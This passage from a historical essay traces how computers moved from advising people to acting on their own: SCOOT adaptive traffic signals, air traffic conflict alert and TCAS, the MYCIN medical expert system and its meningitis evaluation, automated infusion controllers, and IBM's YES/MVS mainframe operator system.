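| Foleshill Road | 5% shorter* | 4% shorter | 8% shorter | −27% |
| Spon End | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | −5% after corrections* |

The three middle columns compare journey times under SCOOT with those under fixed plans. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance. Delay fell by a larger percentage than journey time because most of a journey is spent driving, which better signals can't shorten.

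SCOOT did best where traffic was heavy and hard to predict. On Glasgow's St Vincent Street, where parked lorries often blocked the road between the peaks, it cut delay by about 27 per cent. In Spon End it reduced delays at many junctions, but journeys through one junction took about 15 per cent longer all day, and journeys through another took 11 per cent longer in the evening peak. These increases cancelled the gains.

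Hunt and colleagues put the overall reduction in delay at about 12 per cent. The 5 per cent for Spon End is an estimate of what SCOOT would have achieved if engineers had corrected the two bad junctions before the trial, but it has little effect on the total. Weighting the three areas by their number of signals gives 12.7 per cent with that estimate and 11.7 per cent if SCOOT did not reduce delay in Spon End.

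The same laboratory developed SCOOT and ran the trials, so later results are a useful check. The University of Leeds lists a 19 per cent reduction in delay in London in 1985. In Worcester, delay fell by 11 per cent in the morning peak and 7 per cent between the peaks, but did not fall in the evening. For a 1993 trial at 75 signals in Toronto, DETR's leaflet gives 14 per cent, while US Department of Transportation's *In Toronto, Canada, an adaptive signal control system reduced travel time* (2000) gives 17. All these comparisons were with fixed plans, though not always up-to-date ones. According to the Leeds review, faster journeys may attract more cars, which would reduce the benefit.

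### What engineers still set

Settings chosen by people caused the poor results at the two bad junctions in Spon End. At the first, SCOOT ran a separate stage for right-turning traffic in every cycle throughout the day, although the junction needed it only in the morning peak. SCOOT could adjust the length of this stage but could not leave it out, so its small changes could not make up for the mistake. At the second, engineers had wrongly decided against running the lights at half the group's cycle time, so each pedestrian who pressed the button held up a main stream of traffic for too long. After engineers corrected these settings, the first junction was only about 2 per cent slower than under fixed plans, and the second was 3 per cent faster.

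Engineers decided which stages a junction had and in what order they ran. A program could in principle have chosen the order, but Hunt and colleagues feared more accidents if drivers could not predict which light would come next. Engineers also grouped the junctions, entered the rate at which queued vehicles could leave, and set the minimum green times and the range of cycle times, typically from a minimum of 30 or 40 seconds to a maximum of 90 to 120. Within these limits SCOOT could choose among many timings, which differed only in who waited and for how long.

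Engineers could also choose which of the three kinds of decision SCOOT made at a junction. At level 0 it made none, and the signals ran on a fixed plan. At level 1 it could change the split, at level 2 the offset, and at level 3 both. The top two levels also let it change the cycle time. Staff could change the level while SCOOT was running.

The levels also let a city start cautiously. Hunt and colleagues recommended first leaving the signals on a fixed plan while engineers compared the predicted queues with the real ones. The engineers could then turn on the split decisions one junction at a time, followed by the offsets and finally the cycle time. Refineries could hand over set points to a computer in a similarly gradual way.

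### How far such control has spread

At the start of the 1980s, about 250 computer systems controlled urban traffic signals around the world, most of them using fixed plans. By 1999 more than 170 towns and cities used SCOOT, which became a normal way to control signals on busy streets but did not replace the timing plan.

Toronto adopted SCOOT in 1992 and extended it to about 400 junctions. By 2017 parts of it were obsolete and expensive to run, so the city began to replace it with SCATS, an Australian system that also sets signals from live measurements. By 2025 SCATS controlled 187 signals, and the city planned to add 58 by the end of 2026. Traffic Technology Today reported in an article on the city's retiming programme that 1,500 signals made up 60 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 2,500. With the planned additions, SCATS would control about a tenth of Toronto's signals,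 fewer than SCOOT did at its peak.

Another of the city's systems selects the stored plan that the controller at each junction follows, and checks that the controller follows it. There are usually five plans, for the two peaks, the middle of the day, nights and weekends. If the connection fails, the controllers can stay coordinated for about 24 hours. Engineers still have to keep the plans up to date, and one round of retiming at 337 signals cut delay by an estimated 8.1 per cent. TRL Software's *TRANSYT 17.0 2025 Specification Sheet* (2025) shows that software for calculating such plans is still on sale.

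## Air traffic control: computers that warned and people who gave the orders

By the late 1970s, computers in many cities changed traffic lights without human approval. Other computers tracked aircraft across the United States, but when they detected a danger, they only alerted an air traffic controller. The controller decided what to do and radioed instructions to the pilot, who then moved the aircraft's controls.

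The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran 20 en route centres, which handled aircraft cruising between airports, and separate terminal facilities around busy airports. Before computers tracked aircraft, a controller might identify one by asking its pilot to turn and watching which blip on the radar screen turned, according to the National Research Council. Later, a transponder on the aircraft sent its identity and often its altitude. The computer smoothed the radar data and labelled each blip with the aircraft's identity, altitude and speed. It could also hand an aircraft over from one controller to the next without the two having to talk.

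Two kinds of alarm used these tracks. *Minimum safe altitude warning* alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low or soon will be on its current path. It might have helped the radar operator who noticed the Eastern L-1011's descent near Miami in 1972. *Conflict alert* warns that two aircraft are getting too close.

### How conflict alert works

Conflict alert was running at all 20 centres by January 1976, according to the FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). At first it covered only aircraft above 18,000 feet. The first terminal version started at Houston in January 1978, and by April 1980 the FAA had it working at 62 terminals.

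The computer extends the tracks of two aircraft in straight lines and compares the predicted distance between the aircraft with a minimum. Kathol and Williams (1989) gave the usual en route minimum as 5 miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically in their patent for an improved method, *Process for en route aircraft conflict alert determination and prediction*. Two aircraft are in conflict only if they are inside both limits at the same time.

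Suppose two airliners are flying towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots (nautical miles an hour). They close at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute. If the computer looks two minutes ahead, the alarm starts when they are

5 + 2 × 16 = 37 miles apart.

The alarm starts two minutes before two aircraft would break the 5-mile limit. If they are closing at 16 miles a minute, they would collide 19 seconds after breaking it. If the controller and pilots take 30 seconds to begin a turn, the aircraft are still 29 miles apart. An airliner flying at 480 knots behind another at 420 closes at only one mile a minute, so the alarm starts when they are 7 miles apart, seven minutes before they would collide.

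A centre with 300 aircraft had 44,850 pairs to check, so the computer first discarded those that were clearly safe. AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert* explains that a full check could still take half a minute or more. It reports that the computer looked two and a half minutes ahead for en route traffic, while the FAA's chronology gives two minutes. Terminal computers looked only 40 seconds ahead and used smaller limits, because aircraft fly closer together near airports.

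Many false alarms come from the assumption that aircraft will continue in a straight line. Suppose an aircraft near an airport is 1,300 feet above another and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. In 40 seconds it would be only 300 feet above, inside the 375-foot limit used in some terminal airspace. But if its pilot has agreed to level off 1,000 feet above the other aircraft, the descent will end in 12 seconds and there is no danger. The controller knows this, but a computer that only extends the track does not account for it.

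Measurement errors also cause false alarms, and their effect grows the further ahead the computer predicts. If the computer's estimate of a 480-knot aircraft's heading is wrong by five degrees, the predicted position will be off by about half a mile after 40 seconds and 1.4 miles after two minutes. Designers can allow for this by enlarging the protected zone, but that produces more alarms. Kathol and Williams complained that existing methods produced too many false alarms while still missing some real conflicts. Every alarm took up a controller's time, and frequent false alarms gave controllers less reason to believe the next one.

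### San Diego, 1978

On 25 September 1978, a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 collided with a Cessna near San Diego's Lindbergh Field, killing 144 people. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report*, adopted in April 1979, the air traffic control conflict alert went off 19 seconds before the collision.

The approach controller had earlier pointed out the Cessna to the airliner's crew. They reported seeing it and accepted an instruction to keep clear of it by eye. They then changed to the airport tower's radio frequency, lost sight of the Cessna and never made this clear. When the alarm sounded, the approach controller discussed it with a colleague and decided no action was needed, because he thought the crew had the Cessna in sight. The two aircraft's labels overlapped on his screen, so he couldn't read their heights. He could have used the keyboard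 to separate the labels, but did not try.

San Diego's conflict alert had been in service for seven weeks and had gone off about 13 times a day. The NTSB didn't know how many were false alarms, but both controllers were used to alerts that required no action. The airliner could also have set off the alarm while passing the Cessna safely, because the alarm's horizontal limit was 1.2 nautical miles and the airline's chief pilot considered half a mile enough when overtaking another aircraft by sight.

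FAA procedures required controllers to take "appropriate action" on an alert, but let them judge whether the conflict was already resolved and did not require them to warn the pilots. The NTSB criticised the lack of a required warning, though it could not conclude that a warning would have prevented the collision. It found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to keep clear of the Cessna, or to report losing sight of it. It listed the use of visual separation where radar separation was available as a contributing factor. Board member McAdams dissented because he thought the probable cause should include the faults in air traffic control. AvGeekery's *PSA Flight 182* quotes a version of the findings that includes "the improper resolution by the controller of the conflict alert", which was not in the majority's 1979 findings.

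Even a controller who believed the alarm would have had trouble acting on it. The airliner was on another frequency, so he would have had to ask the tower controller to warn the crew, all within 19 seconds. He could have called the Cessna directly, but its pilots couldn't see the airliner coming from behind.

### AERA: a computer that would issue clearances

Engineers had already proposed bypassing the controller. *The Influence of Surveillance System Parameters on Automated Conflict Detection and Resolution* (Andrews, 1972) describes a 1968 scheme called intermittent positive control, in which a computer on the ground would work out how to avoid a collision and send the instructions to the aircraft by data link.

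The FAA's plan in *The AERA Concept* (1981) went much further. AERA originally stood for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control. Its computers would predict conflicts 10 to 30 minutes ahead and work out clearances (permissions to fly a particular route and height) that avoided them with the least change to each flight. They would then send the clearances by data link or synthetic voice and check that the aircraft followed them. Controllers would manage the system, step in wherever they wanted, and handle cases too complicated for the algorithms.

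The FAA expected large savings in fuel. Controllers had no time to coordinate every flight, so they kept streams of traffic apart with fixed height limits. Until recently they had held flights from New York to Washington to 16,000 or 17,000 feet instead of the preferred 24,000 to 26,000, so the flights burned 7 or 8 per cent more fuel. On one restricted airway in the north-east, the FAA calculated that without the limit a potential conflict would arise only 1 per cent of the time. A computer that could find those few cases would let the other flights climb.

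The plan also had to cover a breakdown of AERA, which might be handling more traffic than controllers could manage without it. The computers would continually prepare backup clearances and store them at neighbouring facilities. After a failure, traffic would thin out automatically until people could keep the remaining aircraft apart. The FAA also considered an interim version that would plan clearances but leave the controller with "final authority" to issue them.

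By 1990 AERA was still only specifications and prototypes. Nelson (2024), an engineer who worked on it at the MITRE Corporation, says in the memoir *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* that about 150 people were developing it there. The FAA had replaced the centres' main computers by 1989, but the new ones did the same jobs as the old. Under the FAA's 1985 plan, the first AERA software would enter service in 1993, and the second and third phases would follow by 2000. Only the third, AERA 3, would have ended the controller's moment-to-moment work and left people to supervise.

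In 1994, Congress cancelled the Advanced Automation System, the computers that AERA needed. The only part of AERA that Nelson knew to be in use by 2011 was a version of the flight plan probe, which checks planned routes for conflicts. Nelson's account suggests that money mattered more than any finding that computers could not do the job. Most of the benefit would have gone to airlines and passengers, and the FAA's costs would not have fallen.

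The FAA published its concept for AERA in March 1981, and controllers went on strike that August, so the strike can't have been AERA's origin. It may still have made full automation more attractive to the government. *Back To The Future*, from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, presents AERA 3 as an attempt to replace "pesky and disruptive" controllers after the strike.

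### TCAS II: an instruction from inside the aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), carried on board aircraft, did bypass the controller. It grew out of a 1970s design that used signals from other aircraft's transponders to determine their height and distance. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Piedmont Airlines flew about 2,000 hours of trials with it in the 1980s. TCAS II, the version for large airliners, first alerts the pilots to a nearby aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

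A resolution advisory comes roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the system is designed for a pilot who responds within about five seconds. If 25 seconds remain and the pilot reacts in five, climbing at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second), the aircraft gains 20 × 25 = 500 feet, ignoring the time it takes to start climbing. A pilot who spends the first 15 seconds checking with a controller gains only 250 feet.

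Like a flight director, TCAS II is an advisory system, since the aircraft keeps flying as before if the pilot does nothing. Advisory systems are usually used so that a person can consider the advice, but here the pilot has no time to do so, and often can't see the other aircraft or know which way its crew is about to go. The National Research Council described TCAS in one passage as recommending manoeuvres and in another as issuing advisories that "mandate" them.

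The rules have moved towards the second description. In January 1989, according to the FAA chronology that aiREFORM reproduces, the FAA published a rule requiring airliners with more than 30 passenger seats to carry TCAS II in US airspace. Under an older rule, which the NTSB quoted in its San Diego report, pilots could not go against a controller's instruction except in an emergency, so a pilot who left an assigned height because of TCAS had to rely on that exception. US rules now list a resolution advisory as a separate reason for departing from a clearance, which permits pilots to follow the advisory but does not require them to. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures are stricter and require pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

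ICAO strengthened its wording after a collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, while their TCAS instructed them to climb. They descended and hit a cargo aircraft that was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The controller didn't know about either advisory, though Nelson describes the collision as a case of a controller overriding TCAS. The aircraft might have avoided each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller.

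A resolution advisory is therefore still advice in the sense that a pilot can refuse it, and must do so if, for example, the manoeuvre would stall the aircraft. But in an ordinary encounter, TCAS selects a climb or descent and the pilot carries it out, much as Sperry's gun crews turned their cranks to follow a pointer. The National Research Council concluded that TCAS had shifted authority away from the controller. Some pilots changed height sharply without telling the controller at the time, and others used the display to adjust their own spacing from nearby aircraft.

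### Were there good reasons to keep people in charge?

Wiener and Curry had given legal liability as one reason why some decisions would stay with people. Liability is a weak argument for having controllers issue every clearance. The court in *State Farm* held a company to a notice that its computer had issued, and the FAA both ran the air traffic computers and employed the controllers. If a computer had given the orders, the FAA would have had to answer for the computer's errors instead of the controllers', which would not obviously have relieved it of responsibility. Regulators can also change what counts as a pilot's fault, as they did for TCAS.

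Rare events are a better reason for keeping people in control, but only if they are also unforeseen. The National Research Council argued that designers cannot anticipate everything, and that people adapt better than machines to unexpected events, including failures of the automation. A collision course is rare too, but engineers can define it exactly and work out a response in advance. TCAS handles only that event, while a controller may face a closed airport, a storm and a pilot who has misunderstood an instruction, all at once.

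Aircraft also carried different equipment. A controller could talk to anyone with a radio, but conflict alert worked only for aircraft whose transponders reported their height. In August 1986 a DC-9 airliner collided with a small Piper that had strayed into controlled airspace near Los Angeles. The Piper's transponder did not report its height, so conflict alert could not compare it with the DC-9's. The NTSB blamed the limits of both air traffic procedures and "automated redundancy", according to FAA's *Boeing 727-214 and Cessna 172/ McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32 and Piper PA-28-181*. But poor equipment limits people as well as computers, since a controller looking at the same radar screen doesn't know the Piper's height either. The FAA had designed AERA to work without special equipment on board, using synthetic voice where an aircraft had no data link.

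The harm an error can do is the hardest reason to assess. A bad decision by SCOOT moves a green light by a few seconds, whereas a bad clearance can kill everyone on two aircraft. At San Diego, however, the computer's warning was correct and the controller's judgement was wrong, so high stakes are not always a reason to leave the decision to a person. The strongest argument for keeping conflict alert advisory was its false alarms. A false alert distracts the controller and weakens trust in the system. If the computer had ordered a turn at each of San Diego's 13 daily alerts, it would have diverted aircraft that were in no danger, possibly towards others. TCAS reduces this risk by waiting until the last half-minute, when predictions are more reliable and there is no longer time to ask a controller. Even so, early versions produced many false alarms in busy airspace, and a pilot who obeyed one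 could disrupt the controller's plans for the surrounding traffic.

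## Medical expert systems: MYCIN and the role of consultant

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that acted as a consultant to doctors treating serious infections. It asked the doctor about the patient and recommended drugs. A doctor choosing an antibiotic often has time to seek advice, whereas air traffic controllers often had less than a minute to respond to a computer's warning. MYCIN sent nothing to the pharmacy, so the patient's treatment didn't change if the doctor ignored the recommendation. In the same years, much simpler machines were adjusting the flow of blood, drugs and insulin into patients without waiting for approval.

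### Why MYCIN became a consultant

Before building MYCIN, the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, considered a program that would check doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn of bad ones. Cohen had been working on a similar program that warned of dangerous drug combinations. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the developers' 1984 book about the project, explains why they decided to build a consultant instead. To recognise a bad prescription, the program would need expert knowledge of antibiotics, and it could then recommend a good one. It would also need data from three Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. The team could put off connecting these computers if a doctor typed in the facts.

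Both versions were advisory, but the first would have checked every prescription, whether or not the doctor wanted a check, as conflict alert checks every pair of aircraft. The second version, the consultant, gave advice only when a doctor asked for it.

Doctors seemed to need help prescribing drugs against infection. The chapter cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 1,035 consecutive patients admitted to a community hospital, 340 of whom received such drugs. A panel of doctors and pharmacists judged only 13 per cent of the treatments rational and 66 per cent clearly irrational. Among the 112 patients who needed a drug against infection but received irrational treatment, 62.5 per cent were given the wrong one for their condition.

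One possible response was for hospitals to monitor and approve antibiotic prescriptions, which would have given someone else power over the doctor's decision. Another was for doctors to consult infectious disease specialists. MYCIN's developers modelled the program on those specialists, for use when none was available. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, the developers thought doctors would be comfortable with the program if using it resembled their usual dealings with consultants. A human consultant gives an opinion, and the doctor responsible for the patient decides whether to follow it.

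### How a consultation worked

MYCIN had to decide whether the patient had an infection that needed treatment, which organisms were probably causing it, which drugs might work against them, and which of those drugs was best for this patient. Identifying the organisms was hard because laboratory results often took a day or two, and a very sick patient couldn't wait that long. MYCIN therefore had to use early clues, such as the organism's shape and how it reacted to a stain.

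*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) described MYCIN as a program with 200 if-then rules, which grew to almost 500 by 1978. MYCIN worked backwards through them. Its starting rule was roughly that if an organism needs treatment, the program should list the possible drugs and choose the best. It then looked for other rules that could establish whether an organism needed treatment. One of these depended on whether the organism was causing disease, since harmless bacteria live on everyone and samples get contaminated. Under another rule, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body was probably causing disease. No rule could determine where the sample had come from, so MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter it.

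MYCIN prompted the user for most laboratory results as soon as it needed them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it applied its rules first and prompted the user only if they produced no conclusion. When an answer ruled out a line of reasoning, MYCIN skipped the remaining questions on that line.

Because medical evidence is often uncertain, MYCIN stored each conclusion with a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). Each rule also had a factor, which came from the specialist who supplied it. One rule said:

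- if the organism is Gram-negative (a result of the staining test),
- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it is aerobic (it grows in the presence of oxygen),
- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

Suppose the doctor is certain about the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and less sure that the organism is aerobic (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three figures and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

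0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

If the lowest figure had been 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have ignored the rule. Now suppose that a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN applies this to the gap that the first rule left between 0.48 and certainty:

0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

Two moderate pieces of evidence therefore make a stronger case together, but no amount of uncertain evidence can bring the total to 1. The numbers express how strongly a specialist thought the evidence supported a conclusion, and are not probabilities. Doctors could attach their own figures to their answers on a scale from −10 to 10. Shortliffe chose this scale partly to discourage them from thinking of probabilities.

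MYCIN also used rules to choose drugs. One 1975 rule proposed five drugs for the organism *Bacteroides*, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top (0.99 each) and erythromycin third (0.57). Another rule excluded clindamycin, erythromycin and three other drugs if the patient had meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Together, these rules would have left chloramphenicol well ahead for a patient with *Bacteroides* meningitis.

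MYCIN had far more discretion than a thermostat. It could choose among 120 organisms, and there are more than three billion ways to pick six of them to treat, although *Major Lessons* points out that most combinations are medically implausible.

### Asking why and how

A doctor who is free to refuse advice needs some way to judge it. The developers' 1973 grant application therefore made explanation one of the program's three main parts, alongside the consultation itself and a way for specialists to add rules. The doctor could reply to any question by typing WHY. If MYCIN had asked where a sample came from, it would display its current goal, to find out whether the organism was significant, and the rule about sterile sites. Typing WHY again moved up the chain of reasoning to the rule that needed this conclusion. Typing HOW moved down the chain to the rules that had led to a conclusion. *Methods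 for Generating Explanations* added the goal of letting a doctor ask why the program had not used a particular piece of information.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning fairly easily because it translated the rules it was using into English. But it could not explain why a rule was true unless the rule's author had added a note. A rule might rest on a known cause, a statistical correlation or a chance pattern at one hospital, and MYCIN treated them all alike. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) similarly objected in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that rules capture what experts do but not their reasons for doing it. Doctors with little experience of a disease had the most to gain from MYCIN, but they were less able than specialists to supply the missing reasons from memory.

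### Ten cases of meningitis

The developers tested MYCIN twice in the 1970s on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood, and specialists approved about 75 per cent of its advice each time. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that these results were hard to interpret because nobody knew what score a human expert would have received. The specialists also knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter with it than with a colleague.

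Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems. A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult past cases of meningitis from a county hospital. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people were five faculty specialists, a fellow training in infectious diseases, a resident (a junior hospital doctor) and a medical student. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, there were 100 prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription, without knowing who had written it or that a computer had taken part. A prescription was acceptable if the rater considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

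| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the prescription, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
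| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest score, but its lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80, which could easily be due to chance. It probably chose drugs about as well as the specialists did, and much better than the student. The faculty averaged only 55.5 per cent, so MYCIN's 65 per cent was a good score in a field where experts often disagreed. In the three cases where most judges didn't accept MYCIN's choice, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half the judges wanted two drugs.

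The hospital's doctors had also covered every treatable cause, but by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those the patient needed at most one.

Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. The test covered only the choice of drug, although MYCIN could also calculate doses from a patient's weight and kidney function. Because the researchers ran the program from prepared summaries, the test could not show whether a busy doctor would be willing to answer MYCIN's questions.

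### Why doctors never used it on the wards

The developers intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and no ward used it routinely. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, whatever the studies showed. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the research computer that ran MYCIN was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

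Some of these problems came from earlier design decisions. The team first planned a program that would collect the laboratory results itself, but with MYCIN, doctors had to copy them from one computer to another. The developers also had MYCIN ask all the questions, so that it wouldn't need to understand ordinary English. A doctor who knew an important fact therefore had to wait for the program to ask about it.

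Other reasons had little to do with doctors. Two of the project's infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford, funding to extend the program's knowledge was hard to get, and the computer scientists wanted to move on. They stopped active research on MYCIN in late 1978. Within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

The team's next program, ONCOCIN, gave advice on chemotherapy and fitted into the doctor's routine much better. It came into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering test results on a screen laid out like the usual paper form, while the program worked out a treatment that they could accept or change. ONCOCIN was also an advisory system, so an advisory role alone did not keep a program out of use.

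### What doctors said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 doctors about computer consultants. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors, 41 per cent of those the researchers wrote to. The survey scored possible features of a program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important):

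| A computer consultant should... | Average score |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

These doctors could tolerate a consultant that was sometimes wrong, as human consultants are, but they were much less willing to let its advice become the standard for judging their work. On average they accepted 5.5 of eight proposed uses of computers in medicine, and they liked programs that helped them more than programs that took over their traditional tasks.

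Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. Their survey doesn't establish this, because it recorded what doctors considered important, not what they used. MYCIN could explain its advice and still went unused. It did much worse at meeting doctors' demand for a program they could easily reach whenever and wherever they needed it.

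*Why doctors don't use computers* found that doctors' attitudes significantly affected how much they used a hospital information system. It also found that practising doctors were more worried than students and residents about how computers would affect their professional role.

### Machines that treated patients directly

At the University of Alabama in Birmingham, the surgeon John Kirklin and the engineer Louis Sheppard used a computer to control infusions for patients recovering from heart surgery. In the late 1960s, it measured the pressure in the left atrium, the chamber that receives blood from the lungs, and pumped in blood when the pressure was too low. In the 1970s, the team added a similar control loop for sodium nitroprusside, a drug that quickly lowers blood pressure. The computer compared the patient's blood pressure with a target and adjusted the pump's speed, much as direct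 digital control adjusted a valve in a chemical plant. If the target was 90 and the reading was 110, the pump sped up, then slowed as the pressure fell. The drug wears off within minutes, so the computer could correct an excessive dose by reducing the flow.

The Biostator, a bedside machine that Miles Laboratories introduced in 1977, controlled blood glucose in people with diabetes. It continuously drew a little blood, measured its glucose, and infused insulin when the level was too high or a sugar solution when it was too low. The patient had to stay connected to it through a vein, so doctors used it for research and for short periods in hospital.

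Both were executive systems with very little discretion. Staff could stop them, but if nobody intervened, the machines went on changing the treatment.

VM, or Ventilator Manager, shared features with both MYCIN and the infusion controllers. Larry Fagan of the MYCIN group developed it to study how a rule-based program could reason about measurements that change over time. MYCIN's method suited data from a single point in time, whereas VM received new readings every few minutes from intensive care monitors. It interpreted the condition of patients on ventilators and suggested changes, such as reducing breathing support when a patient might be ready, and the staff decided whether to make them.

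### Why the simpler machines were allowed to act

Part of the explanation is that the infusion controllers had narrow, measurable goals. Each had to keep a reading close to a target, and the reading soon showed whether it was succeeding. MYCIN's goal was to treat an infection without harming the patient, which no single reading can measure. It can also take days to see whether an antibiotic is working, so a program that adjusted treatment based on results would have faced an extreme form of the delays that made refinery control difficult for computers.

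MYCIN also lacked sensors. A connection to the laboratory computers would have supplied some of its data, but someone would still have had to examine the patient. The lack of sensors can't fully explain why MYCIN only gave advice, because VM received its measurements automatically and still only made suggestions. VM could suggest moving a patient from one kind of breathing support to another, which requires broader judgement than a small change in a pump's speed.

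Liability explains much less of why computers stayed in advisory roles, because fear of lawsuits should have applied most strongly to machines that put drugs into a vein without anyone approving the dose. On average, the doctors in Teach and Shortliffe's survey thought it slightly unlikely that computer consultants would cause serious legal and ethical problems (0.32 on a scale where +2 meant most unlikely). But their opinions varied widely, and the question was about programs that gave advice. Doctors might have worried more about a program that prescribed drugs by itself.

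Professional authority is a better explanation. Teach and Shortliffe compared how doctors responded to two earlier inventions, the CT scanner and programs that took a patient's medical history. Doctors welcomed the scanner, which gave them better information and left them to manage the patient. They were slow to accept the history-taking programs, even though these were accurate and reliable. Teach and Shortliffe suspected that doctors saw the programs as a threat to a traditional part of their work.

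The infusion controllers are consistent with this explanation, even though they acted on patients directly, because they took over work that nurses already did. Nurses adjusted drips to keep a pressure within limits that a doctor had set. With the controllers, the doctor still chose the target, just as a pilot chose the heading for an autopilot to hold. MYCIN's task, by contrast, was central to the doctor's own job. This explanation overlaps with the one about narrow goals, because a doctor can most easily delegate a task whose goal is a number.

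Schwartz and colleagues also considered the harm a mistake could do. In 1987 they knew of few, if any, programs actively serving as consultants to doctors. Nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had been outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, where a missed fault does less harm than a wrong diagnosis. An infusion controller's mistakes could be fatal too, but it kept measuring and could often correct an error within minutes, whereas a wrong choice of antibiotic might go unnoticed for days.

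## Industrial expert systems that moved from advice to action

In the 1980s IBM researchers built YES/MVS, an expert system that helped to run a mainframe, a large computer shared by hundreds of people. Unlike MYCIN, which had no way to send a prescription to the pharmacy, YES/MVS could send commands to the machine it monitored. It could submit a command to an operator for approval or issue the command itself, and IBM used it both ways. Griesmer, Hong and colleagues (1984), in *YES/MVS*, described this as "interactive control over an operating system as an aid to computer operators". The project's later journal article, *A continuous real-time expert system for computer operations*, also describes the program as both controlling the computer and advising the staff.

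MVS was IBM's main operating system for large computers. The Y in YES/MVS stands for Yorktown, New York, where the project began at IBM's research centre in 1982.

### What YES/MVS watched

Mainframe operators mounted tapes, loaded printers and answered the phone while watching several consoles for messages from the computer. When a message indicated trouble, an operator typed queries to investigate it, then a command to fix it. Klein (1985), in *An Expert Systems Approach to Realtime, Active Management of a Target Resource*, explains that each command was simple but choosing the right one took broad knowledge. Written procedures fell behind as the equipment changed, so operators invented their own remedies and passed some on by word of mouth. A problem could last for hours because no single operator knew the whole "bag of tricks".

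YES/MVS received the messages that would normally appear on an operator's console, and it could send the same queries and commands as an operator. Its designers divided the work among separate expert systems, whose tasks included handling hardware errors, faults in the links between computers, supporting programs that stopped abnormally, and shortages of queue space. Klein wrote JESQ, the expert system for queue space.

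Queue space was disk storage that held jobs before, during and after they ran. A job's output stayed there until a printer or another device processed it. If the space ran out, staff had to restart the system, which could interrupt everyone's work for a long time. Operators could free space by speeding up printing, copying large jobs to tape or refusing new work.

### Rules that fire without a consultation

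Unlike MYCIN, JESQ worked forwards, from facts it had already collected. It kept a description of the printers, tape drives and queue in its memory, and repeated this cycle:

1. Compare the conditions of every rule with the facts in memory.
2. If several rules match, choose one, according to the priority of its group, how recent its facts are and how specific its conditions are.
3. Carry out the rule's actions.
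4. Collect any new messages from the mainframe.

If no rule matched, JESQ waited for a message or for its next scheduled query. One of its rules said roughly:

- if queue space is low,
- and a certain printer is working but accepts only small jobs,
- and few small jobs are left to print,
- and large jobs are waiting,
- then raise the printer's limit so that the large jobs can print.

JESQ checked all of these conditions by querying the mainframe, without asking a person. It did this every five minutes normally and every 50 seconds during a shortage. Operators and users were changing the same system, so an old reading might no longer be true. JESQ's own commands could take time to work, or fail, so after issuing one it marked the affected readings as unreliable and ignored them until new ones arrived.

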